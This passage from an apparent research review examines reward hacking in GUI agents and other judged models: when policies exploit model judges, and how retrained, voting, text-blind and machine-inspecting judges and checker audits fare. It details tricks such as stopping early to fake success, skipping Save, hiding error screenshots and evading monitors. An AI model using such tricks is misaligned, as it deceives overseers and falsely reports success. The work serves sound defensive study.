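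### From an observed behaviour to its cause

A published run proves that a behaviour occurs, but developers tend to choose runs that illustrate a point, such as the value of a checklist (the Whole30 run) or of training (the calendar run).

Inspecting rewards by hand gives a better idea of how often false successes occur if the developers choose runs at random and report how many they checked. If they checked 100 accepted runs and found no false successes, the true rate could still be about 3%.

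Identifying the cause of a behavior also requires counting how often it occurred before training. The PAE agent made up answers more often before the judge's verdicts influenced it than after, but someone who saw only the trained agent might have blamed the judge for them.

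## Controlled experiments on other judged models

GUI projects differ in their tasks, policies and judges, so comparing them rarely shows which difference led to reward hacking. In question answering, chat and coding, where each attempt is one short text, researchers can change a single condition and repeat the training. Most of the tricks that policies adopted in these experiments have no equivalent in GUI tasks, but the conditions under which they adopted them may also occur in GUI training.

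### Which flaw a policy takes up

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict before training which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit. Their policy is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that solves mathematics problems. A judge compares each answer with a reference solution, and its verdict is the only reward. The study covers 14 families of worthless answers that such judges sometimes accept, including stray symbols, random characters, and unsupported claims that the answer is correct.

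The audit measures both the judge and the policy. Lyu and colleagues took one example from each family and counted how often the judge accepted it across 471 problems. They also sampled 4,000 answers from the starting policy to find how often it produced each family. With 256 answers per training step, the product of the two rates gives what they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times \text{frequency} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

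Exposure is the expected number of rewarded answers from the family per step. A family that makes up 2% of answers and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.

The original policy almost never gave such answers (19 in 174,760), so Lyu and colleagues trained it to give them. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with worthless ones. Each family of worthless answers made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the shares were rotated across three starting policies so that a family's share of the examples did not depend on how readily judges accepted it.

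They then ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges, including three runs without planted answers. They counted a family as exploited once its wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. At least one family was exploited in 12 runs. In all 12, the first family exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It also had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of these runs and the highest frequency in 2.

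A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether it would be exploited. On hard problems, one judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited with all three starting policies, while the model it was built from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited with only one. The more accurate judge accepted more of the worthless answers, which a test on ordinary answers would rarely include.

Planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a policy would normally see. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more experiments with only two families, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. Exposure again predicted which family the policy exploited first every time. It did not predict what happened next, because in several runs a family that the judge accepted more often later overtook the first. Blocking the first family by rule delayed exploitation by only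 10 or 20 steps, after which the policy exploited another family.

GUI agents already stop early and report success without a judge's reward, so this behaviour would not need to be planted. Incomplete runs are also the failures that judges most often accept, so the behaviour's frequency and its acceptance rate could both be high. Measuring them would take more work than in mathematics, because someone has to know the task to notice a skipped Save, whereas a simple program can recognise an answer made of stray symbols. The judge's error rates may also vary with task type and interface complexity, as Sumyk and Kosovan warn, so a single acceptance rate for early stopping could be misleading.

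A policy may also find a flaw sooner if the behaviour it rewards tends to accompany success. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by giving a judge known biases. One model scored each answer against a list of criteria, and another added a bonus if the answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise of itself. Reward hacking emerged in six of eight combinations of task and feature:

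| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Following instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health advice | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health advice | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |

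The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and is above 1 if good answers contained the feature more often than bad ones. Within each task, hacking started earlier for features with a higher ratio. However, each task had only three features, which may also have differed in how often the policy used them at first. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that two combinations produced no hacking because the features were rare.

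In the mail task, every successful run passes through a page with the switch on. Training that improves real success therefore makes this page more common, and the policy can then skip Save by taking no further action. The parallel with the experiment is incomplete because the experiment's bonus also went to good answers, whereas under a 0/1 reward, a GUI run that has truly succeeded earns nothing extra for looking finished.

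### Hard tasks

In the study by Lyu and colleagues, all 12 runs in which the policy exploited the judge used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None of the 12 runs on easy problems, solved five to seven times in eight, led to exploitation. The judges accepted worthless answers at the same rate, 14.7%, in both sets.

The difference probably arises because GRPO compares each answer with others in its group. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones. An accepted worthless answer therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. This fits the break-even condition, under which a trick needs a lower acceptance rate when honest attempts rarely succeed. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources,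 which could explain some of the difference.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found a similar effect in a coding environment where the policy can interfere with the tests that score it. In experiments repeated ten times each, without countermeasures, the policy learned to hack in every run on hard problems, of which it initially solved 20%, and in 60% of runs on an easier set, of which it initially solved 49%. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easier set. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps changed little, so easier problems seem to do more than delay hacking. The reward did not come from a model judge, which suggests that the effect does not depend on how a judge evaluates answers.

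GUI developers often choose tasks of intermediate difficulty without labelling them. Yang and colleagues do this by removing groups of attempts that all receive the same reward, which they describe as a natural curriculum. However, if the judge marks some failed attempts as successes, a task the agent never solved can stay in the curriculum.

### Ambiguity, reward design and model size

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained vision-language models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. In the main task, the policy receives an image and a question, and should answer harmless requests and refuse dangerous ones. They distinguish three kinds of reward hacking. In decision hacking, the policy makes the choice that earns the highest reward, such as refusing harmless requests. In evidence hacking, it mentions visual details without basing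 its answer on the image. In reward-form hacking, it settles on one template regardless of the input.

Yao and colleagues compared three rewards for this task, all calculated by rules. The outcome-only reward checks for a refusal and compares it with a label for the level of risk. The answer-aware reward adds points for words shared with a reference answer. The evidence-aware reward also gives points for naming things in the image and deducts them for unsupported words. A model with 235 billion parameters then labelled the trained policies' responses. The reward hacking rate is the percentage that it classed as hacking:

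| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Answer-aware | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Evidence-aware | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |
| Answer-aware, with ambiguous items | 30.6 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 15.8 |

Larger models hacked less under every reward, but a bad reward was still unsafe with a larger model. The labelling model also used a ten-point scale to score responses from before and after reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 54.9% of responses scored lower after training with the outcome-only reward, compared with 26.4% with the answer-aware reward. The average change in score, which the study calls the reward–oracle gap, was −0.98 points for the smallest model under the outcome-only reward.

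Another measure, the newly rewarded failure rate, is the share of hacking responses among those that earn more reward than the earlier model's response to the same question. It often exceeded the overall hacking rate, so Yao and colleagues conclude that training creates failures. But some of those responses may have replaced ones that were already bad, so the before-and-after scores are better evidence of harm.

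Ambiguous items raised the hacking rate of the smallest model from 42.6% to 48.1% under the outcome-only reward. That reward gives 2.0 for refusing an ambiguous request and 0.5 for answering it, so some of the increase follows from the reward's design. The answer-aware reward favours answering these requests, yet hacking still rose by 3.3 to 5.1 points, depending on model size. The ambiguous version also added unclear items to the test set, and these may simply have been harder.

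The evidence-aware reward did worse than the answer-aware one at every size. A policy could earn the extra points by naming objects, whether or not they mattered to the answer. In a second task, which involved answering questions about charts, Yao and colleagues had a model judge check the visual evidence instead, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They attribute the difference to the reliability of the check. However, the tasks also differed, and the chart judge was the same model that measured hacking, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge would have appeared to hack less.

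A comparison of algorithms used an extreme reward that paid heavily for one fixed refusal. GRPO produced hacking rates of 48% to 53% across three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others, produced rates of 67% to 68%. The rate for DAPO, a variant of GRPO, fell from 67.2% for the smallest model to 45.5% for the largest. The ranking may not apply to a GUI agent, which cannot earn its reward by repeating one sentence.

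A GUI instruction can also be ambiguous, as when a user asks for something "recently popular" without saying how to measure popularity. A policy could then learn whichever reading takes the least work and still satisfies the judge. The effect of model size is harder to apply to GUI agents. A larger model has little advantage at refusing requests, because refusing takes no skill, but a larger GUI policy might reach more convincing final screens. The sandbox cannot show whether that would outweigh the larger policy's greater ability to do the task.

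### The strength and timing of a penalty

Wang, Hao and colleagues varied the size of the bonus for a chosen feature between 0.3 and 1.0. A larger bonus made hacking begin sooner, but did not noticeably speed up its spread. The fixed format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whatever the bonus. Even when asked for this format, the policy produced it in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A GUI trick that requires careful navigation might also spread slowly because the policy has difficulty performing it, while stopping early requires no new skill.

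*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) studies a policy that answers multiple-choice questions about videos. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct and follows the required format, with no judge involved. To test whether the policy uses the order of events, Xu shuffled the frames and measured the share of answers that stayed the same. That share was already 75% to 78% early in training. It rose to about 91% between roughly steps 16 and 24, at nearly the same time in two runs with different random seeds.

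Xu then penalised correct answers that did not change when the frames were shuffled. The share of unchanged answers levelled off at 91% with no penalty, 67% with a penalty of 1 and 48% with a penalty of 2. With a penalty of 1 from the start, the share rose to 89% before falling, so the tendency to give unchanged answers could develop and then weaken under the same reward.

Accuracy also fell, from 82% to 61% and 55%. Xu suggests that the loss came mainly from answers that did not depend on watching the video. The reward itself could also explain the drop. At a penalty of 1, a correct answer that stays correct after shuffling earns 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. The policy therefore has a small incentive to get such questions wrong, even if individual frames are enough to answer them.

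The penalty also worked better when added early. Xu added it to checkpoints from before, during and after the jump and trained each for 50 more steps. The share of unchanged answers ended at 60% when the penalty was added early, but stayed between 78% and 88% when it was added late. The late run started with a higher share, and 50 steps may not have been enough, since the run penalised from the start eventually recovered from a similar peak. A GUI policy that stops checking the screen after its last click may likewise be easier to correct early, though Xu's penalty required known answers, which GUI developers often lack.

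A developer who lacks known answers might use a second model as a monitor and penalise the outputs it flags. In the coding environment, the policy still learned to hack in most runs with this penalty, and some outputs changed in ways the monitor missed. Monitors with similar accuracy before training performed differently once the policy trained against them. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made random mistakes. The simulated monitors, at 70% and 90% accuracy, worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. This supports the earlier argument that a policy can learn systematic errors but not random ones.

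Heavier penalties suppressed more hacking but could leave the policy giving only wrong answers. Evasion also carried over to monitors not used in training. Training against one monitor lowered its accuracy by 43% and that of three others by 30% to 34%. This supports the earlier concern that a second GUI judge may miss the same tricks as the first.

### What differs on a screen

GUI training may give an agent enough attempts to find common flaws in its judge, even though it takes more compute. One training run in the mathematics experiment by Lyu and colleagues used 76,800 answers and took about five hours on one GPU. Yang and colleagues collected about 54,000 GUI runs over their whole training, and the main stage took about 300 GPU hours. The extra compute mainly limits how often an experiment can be repeated. Lyu and colleagues completed 46 training runs, whereas Yang and colleagues show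 a single training curve for each judge.

In the mathematics experiments, a family had typically earned 234 to 804 rewards by the time it counted as exploited. Yang and colleagues judged about 480 GUI runs per iteration. If 5% of those runs stopped early and the judge accepted 60% of the early stops, early stopping would earn about 14 rewards per iteration. It would reach the same range after 16 to 56 iterations, and the main stage ran for 90. This comparison is rough because the number of rewards needed depends on the learning rate and the task.

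In a GUI task, the policy also has to take many actions before it can fool the judge. For example, it has to find the settings page before it can skip clicking Save there. Real and false success can therefore rise together for a while, as in the mail example of the previous section. A policy that gives worthless mathematics answers doesn't need any such earlier steps, so it can fool the judge without solving any problems.

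The application draws the screenshots, so the policy cannot fill them with arbitrary content, but it can choose which pages to open, which one to leave on the screen, and when to stop. The strings that cause mathematics judges to give undeserved rewards pose the greatest risk when a GUI judge reads the policy's reasoning or final answer. A judge that reads only screenshots avoids much of that risk, but the policy can still exploit it by stopping early.

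These differences leave some conditions with support from GUI training and others with none:

| Condition that favours hacking | Evidence from GUI agents |
|---|---|
| The judge accepts many failures | Supported by two comparisons of judges during training |
| The policy already produces the accepted failure | Partial: false claims occur before training, but nobody has varied their frequency |
| The accepted behaviour also accompanies success | No direct test |
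| Tasks are hard for the policy | No direct test |
| Tasks are ambiguous | Partial: judges err more where annotators disagree, but no training comparison |
| The policy is small | No comparison of false successes by size under one judge |
| A penalty comes late or is weak | No direct test |

A high starting frequency alone does not make a reward hack spread, either in GUI training or in the mathematics experiments. In *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator*, for example, made-up answers became rarer with training.

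Researchers could test the effect of task difficulty without training another agent, using saved runs and verdicts from an earlier experiment. They would group the tasks by the policy's initial success rate and count the false successes in each group over time. The paired verdicts that Wan and colleagues recorded would suit this analysis.

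## Trials of changed judges

Developers can change how many failed runs the judge accepts more directly than they can change the other conditions that favour reward hacking. They have tried retraining the judge, hiding the agent's text from it, querying it several times, and letting it inspect the machine. A lower false-positive rate on recorded runs is only partial evidence that a change works, because a policy can learn to exploit any one kind of failure that the judge still accepts. Trials are more informative when they train a policy with the changed judge and then measure the policy's success without using that judge.

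### Frozen judges

Developers who use a commercial model as a judge cannot retrain its weights, so the judge stays fixed unless someone rewrites the prompt. *Weblica* (2026), a system of reproducible training environments for web agents, uses a prompted GPT-4o as its judge. The judge reads the task, the actions and the screenshots, and agreed with human evaluations 88% of the time. An agreement rate does not show whether a judge's errors are mostly false acceptances or false rejections. In the OSReward test, GPT-4o wrongly accepted 31% of failed runs and wrongly rejected 3.2% of successful ones.

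A frozen judge's pass rates are comparable throughout training because the judge doesn't change. The 30-point rise in CUAJudge's pass rate must therefore have come from changes in the policy's runs. But a frozen judge also keeps its loopholes. If it accepts a skipped Save 60% of the time at training step 5, it still does so at step 75.

A frozen judge can also influence a policy before reinforcement learning begins. *Weblica* collected runs from a 32-billion-parameter agent for imitation and kept only the 51,700 that the judge accepted. Suppose that 100 runs contain 40 successes, 5 early stops and 55 other failures before filtering, and that the judge accepts 90%, 60% and 10% of them, respectively. The filter removes most of the failures but raises the share of early stops among them from 8% to 35%. The policy then learns to imitate failures that the same judge will reward during reinforcement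 learning.

### Refreshed judges

To refresh a judge, a developer pauses training, collects and labels runs of the current policy, and retrains the judge on them, usually together with older examples. Training then resumes with the new judge. If the policy has begun to skip Save, the new examples will include runs that skip it, labeled as failures. A judge fitted only to the untrained policy's runs, like SeekJudge's frozen calibrator, may have had very few such examples.

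*WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early system for web agents, illustrates the case for refreshing the judge. Its judge is a language model trained to read the instruction, the past actions and the HTML of the final page. A run earns a reward of 1 if the model gives "YES" a higher probability than "NO".

After each training phase, the system generates new tasks from those the agent failed, so the judge has to grade tasks that did not exist when training began. If the judge wrongly marks a failed task as a success, the agent earns a reward. If the system also relies on the judge to identify failures, it won't generate new practice tasks from that one.

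Under this scheme, the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter agent on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, rose from 4.8% to 42.4%, so most of what the policy learned must have been useful, even if the judge also rewarded some false successes.

Qi and colleagues also limit how far the policy can move in each phase by penalizing its KL divergence from the previous phase's policy. This can keep the policy closer to runs that the judge evaluates well. But the reference policy changes with every phase, so small changes can add up to a large one.

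Refreshing a judge has several drawbacks, the first of which is the time needed for labelling. Sun and colleagues spent about 800 hours of human work on the 1,019 labelled runs in their benchmark, or about 47 minutes per run, including reviews of disagreements. At that rate, a refresh with 1,000 new labels would take nearly 800 hours. A developer could save time by using one annotator per run and labelling only the runs the judge accepted, which include all false successes. However, labelling only accepted runs would leave wrong rejections uncorrected.

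Refreshing the judge also makes rewards from before and after the change hard to compare. In the mail task, honest attempts earn 0.34 on average and attempts that skip Save earn 0.60, so a policy that does each half the time averages 0.47. If the refreshed judge accepts only 10% of skipped Saves, the average drops to 0.22, although the policy is the same and still completes 15% of its tasks. The developer can separate the effect of the new judge from changes in the policy by scoring a fixed set of saved runs with both versions of the judge.

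GRPO tolerates such a change as long as one version of the judge scores all the runs in a group. In methods that reuse old runs, rewards from the old version would keep reinforcing the trick after the new version rejects it, unless the developer rescored those runs. Qi and colleagues use such a method, keeping earlier runs in a replay buffer that the agent learns from again.

Using a stronger model to label the runs is cheaper than using people, but the new judge may learn the stronger model's mistakes. Yang and colleagues trained OpenWebRL's small judge to reproduce GPT-4.1's verdicts. If a policy found a failure that GPT-4.1 accepts as a success, retraining the small judge on more of GPT-4.1's verdicts would teach it to accept that failure more reliably.

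Even a refresh that correctly teaches the judge about one trick may delay exploitation only briefly. In the mathematics experiments by Lyu and colleagues, blocking the first exploited trick delayed exploitation by just 10 or 20 steps. If the same happens with refreshes, the interval between them would have to be shorter than the time the policy needs to find the next trick.

The trials of OS-Shepherd, ZeroGUI and VAGEN described below do not compare a frozen judge with a refreshed one. A fair comparison would train two copies of the same policy on the same tasks, one with each judge. Both judges would get the same number of labels, because otherwise the refreshed judge might do better just from having more data. The frozen judge would get all its labels before training, and the refreshed judge would get some of them later, on runs of the current policy. A checker would then count the false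 successes under each judge.

### Judges trained on false successes

Sun and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd to reject failed runs that look complete. They trained it in two stages, starting from Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 35 billion parameters.

For the first stage, the researchers gathered runs from several families of agents and had a group of strong models judge each one. They kept only the runs with nearly unanimous verdicts, which removed about 15% of them. They then trained the small model on about 97,000 examples to write a judge's reasoning and verdict. The reasoning and verdicts in these examples came most often from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

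The second stage targeted the remaining mistakes. Sun and colleagues collected about 3,100 runs, mostly false successes, that the judge got wrong when it gave its most probable answer but sometimes got right when it sampled answers at random. They then trained the judge on these runs with GRPO. The judge wrote eight verdicts on each run, and each verdict received a reward of 1.0 if correct, 0.1 if wrong but in the right format, and 0 if in the wrong format.

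| Judge | False-positive rate (%) | False-negative rate (%) | False-positive rate, hard subset (%) | False-negative rate, hard subset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 40.1 | 1.1 | 85.9 | 2.3 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 14.0 | 13.4 | 42.4 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, untrained | 25.5 | 7.6 | 63.1 | 16.3 |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 13.8 | 15.0 | 39.9 | 31.4 |

Training raised the share of failed runs that the 9-billion-parameter judge catches from 59.9% to 86.0%, and from 14.1% to 57.6% on the hard subset. By the break-even rule, honest attempts under the untrained judge would have to succeed at least 78% of the time to earn as much as failures like those in the hard subset. Under OS-Shepherd-9B, the threshold falls to about 39%. That is a large improvement, but Claude Opus 4.8 is still harder to exploit in this way, with a threshold of 24%.

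Much of the gain comes from greater strictness. On the hard subset, the 9-billion-parameter judge catches 43.5 percentage points more of the failures but accepts 31.4 points fewer of the successes, so the average of the two rates rises by only six points. Sun and colleagues found that most of the improvement in accuracy came from the first stage. The second stage hardly changed the judge's error rate and mainly replaced wrong acceptances with wrong rejections.

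Another limitation is that the second stage trains only on mistakes that the judge sometimes avoids, because GRPO gets no training signal from a run on which all eight verdicts are wrong. The training set therefore excludes failures that the judge accepts every time, which are the ones a policy can exploit most reliably. Training on similar runs may help the judge catch them, but the method does not target them directly.

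The first-stage labels have a related weakness because strong judges tend to be wrong about the same runs. If all of them mistake a failed run for a success, it passes the agreement filter and enters the data as a success. Still, these errors cannot have been overwhelming, since OS-Shepherd improved when measured against human labels.

To test whether the improvement carried over, Sun and colleagues compared OS-Shepherd's verdicts with the checkers of OSWorld, AndroidWorld and WebArena. It agreed with the checkers more often than any other open judge on OSWorld and AndroidWorld, and about as often as the best commercial judges on WebArena. It caught far more failures than general Qwen judges, including one with 397 billion parameters. On WebArena, where most runs fail, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model was less accurate than a judge that rejected every run. Sun and colleagues describe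 the average of failures caught and successes accepted as roughly flat across these tests, so the improvement that carried over was again largely greater strictness.

OS-Shepherd-9B costs about $68 for 51,200 verdicts, which is cheap enough for training. But Sun and colleagues do not report training a policy on its rewards, so their tests do not show how well it would resist reward hacking.

### Hidden text and unanimous votes

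Yang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroGUI*, changed the judge's input and the number of verdicts it gives, without retraining it. Their judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, receives the instruction and every screenshot, but none of the agent's text, because that text may report a success the agent did not achieve. They run the judge four times with random sampling, and the agent's run earns a reward of 1 only if all four verdicts are yes.

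Under the prompt, the judge must describe each screenshot before deciding, and must fail any run that completed the task at some point but did not leave it completed at the end. In the prompt's worked example, an agent selects two emails and opens a save window. The example verdict is failure, because no screenshot shows that the agent saved the emails.

To test these choices, Yang, Su and colleagues labelled a sample of runs by hand and applied several versions of the judge to it. They then trained a separate policy with each version and tested each policy on OSWorld tasks in a browser, an email client and a video player. The fourth column of the table is calculated from precision and recall.

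| Judge | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Failures accepted per 100 successful runs in the sample | Test success after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots and the agent's text, one answer | 44.3 | 74.5 | 94 | 24.0 |
| All screenshots, one answer | 53.7 | 61.7 | 53 | 25.6 |
| All screenshots, voting | 61.5 | 51.1 | 32 | 27.2 |

When the judge could read the agent's text, it accepted about a fifth more of the successes but three quarters more of the failures. The policy trained on that judge did worst of the three. Yang, Su and colleagues conclude, as Sumyk and Kosovan do, that false positives harm training more than false negatives. However, successive policies in the ranking differ by only 1.6 points. Repeated tests of the same agent on the full benchmark varied by about one point, and scores on a smaller set of tasks should vary more, so the ranking is suggestive at best.

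This seems to contradict Sun and colleagues, who recommend giving the judge the full text history. They measured accuracy on runs by capable agents, whose text is often reliable. But the agent in *ZeroGUI* completed only 11.3% of OSWorld's feasible tasks before training, so most of its claims of success were probably false.

Hiding the agent's text from the judge removes one way to mislead it, but a policy can still leave a screen that makes a failed task look complete. The judge also loses useful information, such as whether the agent clicked Save, and cannot grade tasks whose result is a written answer.

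Whether voting protects against hacking depends on why the judge accepts a trick. Suppose that under the four-vote rule, the judge in the mail task accepts 75% of successes and 3% of ordinary failures, so honest attempts earn an average reward of about 0.25. If each vote has an independent 60% chance of accepting an attempt that skips Save, all four accept it 13% of the time, and the trick earns less than an honest attempt. But the 60% may mean that the judge accepts the same six in ten recordings on every vote. The trick then still earns 0.60, and voting has widened its lead over honest attempts from 0.26 to 0.35.

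The results in *ZeroGUI* are closer to the second case. With independent votes and the same chance of acceptance for every successful run, requiring unanimity would have cut recall from 61.7% to about 14%, but recall fell only to 51.1%. About 60% of the wrong acceptances also survived the vote. The judge therefore repeats most of its mistakes on particular runs, as the high agreement between different judges in OSReward also suggests, and a policy can learn to produce such runs.

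The full method trains first on generated tasks and then on the test tasks, with the judge's verdicts as the reward throughout. On OSWorld, the success rate of UI-TARS-7B-DPO rose from 17.7% to 20.2%. OSWorld's checkers produced those scores, so the gain reflects more than higher ratings from the judge, but the agent had already practised on the test tasks.

The agent got worse at OSWorld's 30 impossible tasks, for which the correct response is to declare failure. Its success rate on these tasks fell from about 90% to about 70%, as calculated from the published averages for all 369 tasks and for the 339 feasible ones. Yang, Su and colleagues suggest that false positives may have made the agent overconfident, or that the judge lacks the knowledge of the software needed to recognise an impossible task.

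Overconfidence would fit reward hacking, since the agent would have learned to attempt impossible tasks and stop at a plausible screen instead of refusing. But the untrained agent may have refused too often. If so, learning to keep trying would raise success on feasible tasks, as happened here, and lower it on impossible ones. Counting wrongful refusals on feasible tasks would help decide between these explanations. A second agent, Aguvis-7B, showed no such drop on impossible tasks, but it had succeeded on only about 10% of them to begin with.

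Adding impossible tasks to the training set helped. In the three test programs, success on impossible tasks was 41.3% with them and 22.1% without.

### Judges that inspect the machine

Neither training nor voting can give a judge information that the recording does not contain. A second agent can look for that information by operating the machine after the run ends. ProRe, a 2025 system, uses two models for this. According to *Agentic Reward Modeling*, one chooses what to check and the other carries out the checks on the device. The system then compares the results with the evidence from the recording.

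*Agentic Reward Modeling* presents a rival system called VAGEN, in which one agent does the whole job. Before it starts, a language model rewrites the record of the run. It keeps the policy's descriptions of the screen and its actions, and discards its plans. The verifying agent then works through up to three stages:

1. It reads the rewritten record and the last screenshot, and gives a verdict if the evidence is clear.
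2. If not, it asks for earlier screenshots that might settle the question.
3. If those are not enough, it acts on the machine. It can run commands, execute Python code, or use the mouse and keyboard.

In the mail task, the third stage would reload the settings page. If the policy never clicked Save, the switch would be off.

The paper compares VAGEN with other methods on 361 OSWorld tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge for every method. The rates below are calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures, which are measured against human-corrected labels. By those labels, UI-TARS-1.5-7B succeeded in roughly 30% of its runs as an agent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 65%. The second and third rows are prompted versions of the methods in *WebRL* and *ZeroGUI*, so the second row does not show the judge that Qi and colleagues trained for *WebRL*.

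| What the judge uses | False-positive rate, UI-TARS runs (%) | False-positive rate, Claude runs (%) | False-negative rate, UI-TARS runs (%) | False-negative rate, Claude runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot | 10 | 23 | 47 | 27 |
| Last screenshot and all actions | 7 | 13 | 44 | 23 |
| Screenshots only, up to 15 | 10 | 25 | 21 | 12 |
| ProRe's checks | 9 | 19 | 18 | 9 |
| VAGEN's three stages | 5 | 11 | 10 | 5 |

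VAGEN has the lowest error rate in every column. Most of its advantage comes from operating the application. Measured against the checkers' labels, its accuracy on the UI-TARS runs was 85.0%. This fell to 80.9% without the mouse and keyboard, and to 84.5% without commands and Python code.

Every method in the table, including VAGEN, wrongly accepts about twice as large a share of the stronger agent's failures as of the weaker one's. A more capable agent probably leaves a more complete result when it fails, so even a judge that inspects the machine needs new tests as the policy improves.

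*Agentic Reward Modeling* also reports training results. UI-TARS-1.5-7B practised about 6,000 generated tasks with GRPO, with 16 runs per task. OSWorld's checkers then measured its success:

| Reward | Success on OSWorld (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 22.4 |
| ProRe | 30.5 |
| VAGEN | 34.3 |

VAGEN's lead over ProRe is about 14 of the 361 tasks, and some of that lead could be due to chance. The larger gain over the untrained agent shows that training with such a judge can improve an agent's real skill. The paper doesn't report pass rates under the judge during training, so the unconfirmed gain can't be calculated.

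The policy still has some control over whether the verifier reloads the page. VAGEN stops at the first stage if the last screenshot and the record seem clear, and the record includes the policy's account of what was on the screen. A policy could learn to leave a page so convincing that the verifier never reloads it. To prevent this, a developer could have the verifier reload the page in some runs regardless of how clear they look. In the mail example, where a skipped Save passes 60% of the time, the verifier would have to do this in about half of the runs it would otherwise accept before honest attempts earned more reward than skipping Save. This assumes that reloading always exposes a skipped Save.

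An inspection can still be too shallow. For example, a verifier that checks only whether a file exists will accept an empty file with the right name. Like a person writing a checker, the verifier must select what to check, but it does so again for each run.

Inspection also takes many steps, an average of 15.3 per verdict for VAGEN on the UI-TARS runs. At that rate, the 96,000 runs in the training experiment would require about 1.5 million verification steps. The machine must stay in its final state until the verifier has finished, and the verifier must not change the evidence. If it clicked Save while looking around, it would complete the task for the policy. The paper recommends a sandbox with limited permissions, and for repeated checks it uses a prompt and a second model to keep the verifier from altering anything important.

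Repeated checks may be more useful with VAGEN, whose judges inspect the machine, than in *ZeroGUI*. Voting among several judges raised VAGEN's accuracy more than that of the other methods. *Agentic Reward Modeling* suggests that this is because VAGEN can check the machine in a different way each time, whereas a judge that reads a fixed recording gets the same misleading screen on every vote.

### Evidence chosen by the agent

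SmartSnap, another 2025 system, trains the policy both to carry out the task and to gather evidence that it succeeded. In the mail task, such an agent would save the setting, reload the page and present a screenshot showing the switch still on. This could keep a judge from rejecting successful runs for lack of evidence, and it doesn't require a second agent to operate the machine.

Letting the policy select what the judge sees also makes it easier to hide a mistake, because the policy can leave out the screenshot with the error message. If the judge saw the whole run, the policy would have to avoid leaving any trace of the mistake. Suppose a failed run contains ten screenshots, and each has an independent 5% chance of convincing the judge by itself that the run succeeded. A screenshot picked at random would convince the judge 5% of the time, but a policy that had learned which screenshots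 are convincing would find at least one in 40% of its failed runs.

Whether the policy can cheat therefore depends largely on what evidence the judge requires. If the judge accepts any screenshot of the switch in the "on" position, the policy gains nothing by reloading the page. If it requires a screenshot taken after a reload, skipping Save no longer works, because the switch will appear "on" only if the setting was saved. The judge would also need the action history to confirm the reload. For each task, a person or model has to work out what evidence can't be obtained without doing the task, and a mistake there opens a new loophole.

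A developer could let the agent point to its evidence and still show the judge the rest of the run. The agent then couldn't hide an error message, but the extra screenshots might make some judges more lenient, as Wan and colleagues found with CUAJudge.

SmartSnap is hard to compare with the other methods because the policy itself gathers the evidence, so SmartSnap cannot judge the runs of an agent that was not trained with it. *Agentic Reward Modeling* left it out of its tests for this reason. A direct test would train the same policy twice, once with a judge that sees only the evidence the policy selects and once with a judge that sees the full run, and use a checker to count the false successes in each.

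## Audits of judges and checkers

A checker can count a judge's false successes only if its own verdicts are right, and a lenient checker may miss the same failures as the judge. A team that suspects reward hacking therefore has to audit both. It can test them on results known to be wrong, or have people review runs that the judge or checker accepted.

### Corrupted and empty files

In *Who Grades the Graders?* (2026), Shi, Sharma and colleagues tested checkers for office work such as spreadsheets and financial memos. They work at Scale AI, which sells training data and verifiers for agents. They used coding models to write 603 checkers, each of which gave full marks to its reference answer. For 38 tasks, they then replaced the most important number in the finished document with a wrong one.

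None of the 38 checkers failed the corrupted document. Twenty-five gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the wrong number but lowered the score by only 0.4% to 10.7%, because the number was one weighted item among many. If such a score served as a reward, a run with a wrong total and tidy formatting could score higher than a run with the right total and a few untidy cells. Shi, Sharma and colleagues recommend a hard gate, a rule that fails the whole document if a core fact is wrong. Documents that pass the gate can still get partial credit on the other items.

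Checks can also be too weak to detect that the agent did nothing. Shi, Sharma and colleagues report that blank templates and unedited original files scored over 80% with some checks, but they do not say on how many tasks. A policy whose honest attempts average below 80% on such tasks would earn more by submitting an untouched file, which takes almost no skill.

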